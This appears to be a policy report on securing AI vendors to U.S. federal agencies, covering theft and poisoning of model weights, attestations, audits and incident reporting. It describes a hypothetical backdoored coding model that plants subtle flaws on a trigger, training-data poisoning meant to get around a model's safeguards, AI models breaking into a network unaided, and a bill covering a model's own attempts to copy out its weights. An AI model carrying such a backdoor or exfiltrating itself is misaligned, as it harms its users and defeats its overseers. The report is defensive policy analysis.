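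Tampering may require moving only a small amount of data in, so a limit on outgoing data wouldn't prevent it. The XZ backdoor fitted into a few test files, and researchers have poisoned models with about 250 documents. The attacker may not need to enter the developer's network. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, acting alone and without a government's resources, put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek later used for training. The text gave users a way around the finished model's safeguards.

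Banerjee and Aarne are more worried about attacks that make a model serve the attacker's aims. In their hypothetical, Chinese intelligence poisons an American coding model so that it adds subtle flaws only when it detects American software. The flaws look like ordinary mistakes. Nobody notices for nine months, and by then the model has written much of the country's new code. This is speculative, and an attacker would need to be confident that the trigger would survive training and testing. But one successful operation could reach every customer, as the SolarWinds attack did.

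RAND's 2024 security levels deal only with theft. Many of the measures, such as limiting who can access the weights, also make tampering harder, but a company could reach a high level without checking its training data for poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne argue that government and industry have given too little attention to protecting against tampering, and that no comparable framework existed for it.

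The federal requirements are weak against both theft and tampering. The form's first clause includes useful basic protections against theft, but it may not cover the servers that run the finished model. SBOMs and equipment lists do almost nothing to stop someone from copying a file. The supply-chain and provenance clauses do address tampering, and they fail mostly when a trusted source makes the change, as Jia Tan did.

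Which threat matters more depends on the company. Theft is a major concern for a leading developer because its weights are valuable and secret. The example vendor started with weights that anyone can download, so a foreign intelligence service would gain fairly little by stealing its version. It would gain more by changing the model's answers to a federal agency, or by stealing the agency's questions, which could reveal what officials are working on. Neither RAND's list nor the attestation form is mainly about that kind of theft.

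### When a break-in costs $168

Skilled attackers have always been scarce, which protected many companies that weren't worth their time, but AI is changing this. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised a simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

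The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The models' safeguards were also off, while a real attacker would have to get around them or use a model without any. Still, an earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded on this network, so the trend is bad for defenders.

Cheap attacks matter mainly because they allow more attempts. Suppose an attempt on a careless company works 10% of the time, and good basic practices cut that to 1%. The table shows the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. The numbers are illustrative and treat the attempts as independent:

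| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (careless company) | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% (good basic practices) | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The basics remove nine-tenths of the risk from an attacker who tries once, but only about a third of the risk from one who tries 100 times. In the past, mostly states and a few determined criminals would have made 100 serious attempts on one company, but at $168 each, 100 attempts now cost $16,800. Attempts aren't independent, because a defense that stops one will often stop similar ones, so a well-run company would probably do better than the figures in the table.

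For now, basic security practices seem to be holding up well against most AI-assisted attacks. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in these attacks since September. The center described them as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. Cheaper attacks make basic practices more valuable, because many more people will be able to exploit a company that lacks them. They also make those practices less adequate as a final goal.

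### How much is a signature worth here?

The best argument for self-attestation is that states use easy routes too. An intelligence service with a stock of zero-days has little reason to risk one if a stolen password will do. The review board considered the Microsoft theft preventable, and the settings OpenAI was missing would have stopped the TanStack download. If having to sign an attestation gets more companies to adopt such practices, attackers have to fall back on slower and riskier methods. In the XZ attack, for example, Jia Tan prepared for more than two years, and the operation failed within weeks. RAND also generally recommends that companies implement each security level properly before investing in the next, so a company that wants to resist a state has to do the basics anyway.

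This argument depends on the signature changing what companies do, and the defense contractors' inflated scores give reason to doubt that it does. The argument also applies better to an agency's suppliers as a whole than to one supplier that a foreign intelligence service particularly wants to breach. Making attacks harder on average may protect many companies, while the service puts in the extra effort for the one it needs.

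The case against the form is stronger when an agency is considering a particular supplier. A company can sign honestly without knowing that an intruder is in its systems, and the form's standard is meant for attackers weaker than a state. The form doesn't cover insiders, limits on copying model weights, or independent layers of defense. RAND recommends two such layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. An official who knows only that a supplier has signed might reasonably think it is secure and give it work too sensitive for its defenses.

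The signed attestation, if true, is therefore useful evidence about a supplier's defenses against ordinary criminals. The agency can worry somewhat less about a stolen password at the example vendor, but it has learned almost nothing about whether a foreign intelligence service already has access to the vendor's rented machines, or whether someone tampered with the base model before the vendor downloaded it.

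## What would make a supplier's assurances stronger?

An agency that wants more than a signed attestation can ask for the supporting records, have someone check them, monitor the supplier's systems, try to break into them, or require the supplier to report break-ins.

| Remedy | What it checks | Who checks | How often | Main cost | What a skilled intruder could still hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
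| Evidence with the attestation | Whether records support the promises | The agency | At each sale or release | Small once tools produce the records | Anything the supplier's own tools missed |
| Third-party assessment | Whether required protections exist | A private assessor, whom the supplier usually pays | Every one to three years | Fees of $30,000 to $50,000 for a small defense contractor | Access outside the assessment's scope, or gained after it |
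| Continuous monitoring | Whether settings and activity stay as promised | The supplier, which shares results | Daily or more often | Setup, and staff to read the alerts | Activity that looks like an employee's normal work |
| Government tests and attack exercises | Whether skilled people can get in | A government team or hired testers | Occasionally | Scarce experts | Methods the testers didn't try |
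| Mandatory incident reporting | What the supplier has discovered | The supplier | After a discovery | Little until something happens | Everything, until someone notices |

### Software Fast Track

The Defense Department's Software Fast Track combines the first three. Katie Arrington, then acting as its chief information officer, created the program with a memo on April 24, 2025, according to the Department of Defense's *Software Fast Track Initiative* (2025). She wanted to cut software approval times from months to days or even hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Opening the Throttle on New Rules for Software*.

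*DoD CIO's Software Fast Track (SWFT) Initiative* (Carpenter, 2025) outlines a process in which a supplier submits evidence that it meets the requirements, an outside assessor reviews it, the Department of Defense decides whether to approve the software, and automated monitoring continues afterward. DevX reports that the assessment would cover 12 risk factors, ranging from cybersecurity to the company's finances. The Department would also receive two SBOMs for each product, one from the supplier and one from the assessor, and use AI to look for differences between them.

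Comparing two software bills of materials (SBOMs) for the same product makes it harder for a supplier to leave out an embarrassing component. But SBOM tools give different results so often that most differences would probably come from the tools. The comparison would work much better if both sides used the same tool on the same files. It still wouldn't have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, because even an accurate SBOM couldn't reveal it.

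The Department of War's *SWFT RFI Combined Summary* analyzes 420 responses from companies asked what they could provide. Ninety percent said they would supply an SBOM, but only 68% of those, or about 61% of the total, clearly meant one for their own software. Almost all offered assessment reports, such as vulnerability scans, but only 22% offered a plan of action for fixing known gaps, which may be the more revealing document.

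Many companies didn't know what would count as a valid attestation, or whether they could sign it themselves. Some also struggled to get complete information from their own suppliers. A few companies, including AI firms, objected that the SSDF wasn't designed for products like theirs. The Department suggested that this might be only a perception, since the companies gave few details. The AI firms' objection was reasonable, though, because the SSDF has no tasks for protecting model weights or training data.

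The program's progress is unclear. Anchore, which sells SBOM tools, describes January 2026 as an implementation milestone, but there appears to be no public count of products that have gone through the process. Executive Order 14144 would have required similar evidence from civilian suppliers.

Since September 8, 2026, the Department has required its own software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved when they use AI to write or test code (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Teams keep this record with the software's other security evidence. It would help the Department find code written by a model that later turned out to have a backdoor, but it doesn't cover how a supplier trained that model.

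### Do outside assessments improve security?

The Defense Department had planned to address contractors' inflated scores through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which private assessors would have checked many of the companies that now score themselves. The Department suspended that phase on July 13, 2026, a few months before it was due to begin. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Department will rely on self-assessments and selected government-led assessments in the meantime. *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes by late October.

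Outside assessors find problems that companies don't report, as the LOGZONE and MORSECORP cases show. Those cases are evidence that assessments make scores more accurate, which isn't quite the same as improving security. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of break-ins at assessed and unassessed defense contractors. The Cyber AB says there is "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification", but it accredits the assessors and so has an interest in promoting their work.

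Some of the best evidence on auditing comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in which some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Security is harder to measure than pollution, but a security assessor who depends on repeat business has the same reason to be lenient.

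CMMC contractors also hire their own assessors. PreVeil, which sells compliance products to contractors, reports that more than 100 of its customers have perfect scores of 110. These customers may be well prepared, but an outsider can't tell from the scores alone.

A strict assessor can still examine the wrong things. SolarWinds had been through an outside evaluation before it was attacked. CMMC concerns the protection of certain government information. Harper reports that Kirsten Davies, the Department's chief information officer, complains that it never mentions the security of manufacturing lines. An assessor could similarly give the example vendor's office network a perfect score without examining the machines the vendor uses for fine-tuning.

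Results also go out of date. Davies wants to move away from "point-in-time assessments" because security changes constantly, and an AI vendor may replace its model every month.

There aren't enough assessors either. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, reports that experts think the CMMC program needs thousands of third-party assessors and has around 100. PreVeil puts the defense industry at about 80,000 companies, or 800 per assessor, though not all would need an outside assessment. For classified software, assessors also need security clearances, which GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization* describes as a bottleneck. Presumably even fewer assessors know how to examine a training pipeline.

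### Continuous monitoring and attack exercises

Continuous monitoring would help most when a company has only partly rolled out a protection. Before the TanStack attack, an automated daily check could have listed the two OpenAI devices that lacked the new security settings, while an annual assessment might have sampled other devices and missed them.

The example vendor could send the agency a daily report with the number of accounts that can read its weights, the hash of the model now running, and the age of any unfixed flaws. But these reports would come from the vendor's own systems, so an intruder with enough control could falsify them. Hardware attestation would make the hash harder to fake. The agency would also need someone to read the reports, and agencies have had trouble just keeping track of attestation forms.

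In an attack exercise, testers try to get past a company's defenses, which is a much harder test than checking that the defenses exist. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires selected financial institutions to have testers attack their live systems at least every three years, using the methods of real attackers. A similar exercise at an AI company could have testers try to copy out the model weights and to change some training data without anyone noticing.

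If the testers break in, the company has a definite problem to fix. The agency learns less from a failed attempt, because testers usually have weeks while an intelligence service has years. Testers may also miss an intruder who is already inside. Exercises should become cheaper now that AI break-ins cost so little, so companies could afford to run them far more often than every three years.

### Reporting stolen weights

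Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) as S. 4656 on June 2, 2026. The bill would require a reporting clause in the Defense Department's contracts with companies that supply frontier models, meaning models the Secretary designates as especially significant for national security. New contracts would need the clause starting 30 days after the bill became law, and existing ones within 90 days.

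A supplier would have 72 hours after discovery to report any of the following:

- theft of model weights, or unauthorized access to them;
- a foreign adversary's attempts to get sensitive information about a model, including through insiders;
- a supply-chain compromise that could affect the model it provides;
- poisoned training data, or unauthorized changes to the model or its safeguards.

The definition of theft includes credible evidence of an attempt, and a model's own attempts to copy its weights out. The report would have to describe what the supplier knew about how the compromise happened and whether anyone had accessed, altered or stolen the weights. The Secretary would then have seven days to notify Congress.

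The bill needs to resolve an overlap between two reporting deadlines. Suppliers have 72 hours to report credible evidence of a serious vulnerability that could lead to theft, but seven days to report a serious vulnerability that could allow someone to extract a model. The same flaw could fit both descriptions. The reporting section also sets no specific penalty for a late report, so the Department would have to rely on its usual remedies under the contract.

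The larger limit is that the reporting deadline starts at discovery, so a supplier that never notices a theft has nothing to report. Reporting could still help other companies, because the Department could warn them about a method of theft that had worked once.

The bill went to the Armed Services Committee and doesn't appear to have gone further. In October, Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks proposed a second bill, for suppliers with AI deals worth $100 million or more. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that these companies would also have to disclose who has access to their weights, and certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. The attestation form doesn't require suppliers to recertify at regular intervals.

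### Section 1513

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), which became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defense authorization act, already requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a broader security framework for AI and make contractors follow it. The framework must cover theft, tampering, data poisoning, insider threats and continuous monitoring. It applies to weights, training data and source code, and to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Department.

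This would fill several gaps in the attestation form, particularly on model weights and insider threats. The framework must also prioritize the most capable AI systems, and its strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems. That level of protection is much closer to what a company would need against a foreign intelligence service.

The Secretary must also weigh these benefits against the drawback of slowing AI development. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) contrast this requirement with a January 2026 strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins". They think Congress may have to press the Department to take the risks seriously.

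Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that the law sets no deadline for the framework. The Department owed Congress a progress update by June 16, 2026, but as of early December it doesn't seem to have published a framework or proposed contract terms. The CMMC suspension complicates matters further because the law requires the Department to build on existing programs, including CMMC, as far as feasible. CMMC began with a defense law for fiscal year 2020 and took years to finalize.

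Even a finished framework would miss the example vendor, which sells only to a civilian agency, and the developer of its free base model.

### Europe and Illinois

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to most hardware and software products sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, whoever buys them. Under the text adopted in 2024, most duties begin on December 11, 2027. Manufacturers must prepare an SBOM that covers at least the top-level components, whereas CISA's 2026 guidance calls for all components. Manufacturers must give the SBOM to regulators on request but don't have to show it to customers.

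The Act matches the kind of assessment to the product:

| Product | Examples | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Most software | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Browsers, password managers | The manufacturer if it follows recognized standards, otherwise an outside body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls | An outside body |
| Critical | Smartcards | An outside body, or a certification scheme if the EU requires one |

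This assigns scarce assessors to the products whose failure would do the most damage. But language models have no category of their own, so a manufacturer could sell one on its own assurance unless the product fell into a listed category. The Act might not cover the example vendor's API, because it generally applies to online services only when they are part of a product.

The reporting requirements began earlier, on September 11, 2026. After learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, a manufacturer has 24 hours to give a first warning and 72 hours to give more detail. Unlike S. 4656, the Act has its own penalties, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover for the most serious violations.

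Illinois SB 315, signed in July 2026 and effective at the start of 2027, focuses on a few large companies. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, so there is no evidence yet of how well they work. A developer may release several models between audits. If auditors mainly check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

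### What this costs a small vendor

The Small Business Administration estimates that CMMC can cost a small firm about $593,800 with an outside assessment, or $388,600 if the firm can assess itself, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). It says that these costs have led many small contractors to leave defense work or consider leaving. The two figures may describe different kinds of firm, but they suggest that about two-thirds of the cost would remain without an outside assessor. PreVeil puts the assessor's fee for a small or medium-sized business at $30,000 to $50,000, partly because every assessment needs a team of three, regardless of the company's size.

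The rest goes on IT systems and documents. Better systems are presumably worth having, but critics of compliance have a good argument about the documents. If one of a company's two security engineers spends a month collecting screenshots for an assessor, that engineer isn't fixing flaws that month. Davies similarly says that "Compliance doesn't equal security."

Automation could reduce this problem. Automated tools produced 91% of the risk records from companies that clearly told the Department how they produce them. An agency would save a small vendor a lot of work by accepting those records as they are instead of asking for the same facts in its own format.

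Random audits would also cost less than assessing everyone. In the earlier example, a supplier with a $1 million contract did better by being honest if the chance of getting caught was above 20%. Suppose an agency audits a quarter of its suppliers each year and an audit always finds the problem, so the chance of getting caught is 25%. At $40,000 per audit, this costs an average of $10,000 per supplier and requires only a quarter as many assessors as assessing everyone. If the agency chose and paid the auditors, it would also remove the conflict of interest seen in the Gujarat experiment.

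### What to ask of each supplier

These tiers combine ideas from the sources, including NIST's AI guidance, RAND's security levels, Software Fast Track and the two Senate bills. No agency has adopted them. Each tier adds to the one above it.

| Situation | Example vendor | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Any federal sale | A signed statement about specific practices, such as multi-factor authentication on machines that hold weights; an SBOM that names the base model; a list of what the vendor couldn't verify; reports of break-ins within 72 hours | The same, plus signed model files and records of how it checked its training data |
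| Sensitive agency data | Automated evidence for each promise; random audits that the agency pays for; access for the agency to records of its own account | A yearly assessment of training and serving machines by an assessor the developer didn't choose; a new certification every 90 days |
| A foreign intelligence service is a likely attacker | Hosting on machines the agency controls, and independent tests of the base model | RAND's SL4 or higher; hardware limits on copying weights; long attack exercises that include insiders and training data |

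The first tier costs fairly little, and a small company should be able to meet it. It leaves out broad promises, such as to develop software securely.

In the third tier, the two suppliers need different treatment. A frontier developer has to protect its weights and can afford to spend heavily on it. The example vendor can't afford to defend its rented machines against a foreign intelligence service, so the agency should run the model itself. That protects the agency's questions much better, but it does nothing about a backdoor already in the base model, so the agency should also limit what the model can do without a person's approval, such as sending data outside the agency or changing code in a live system.
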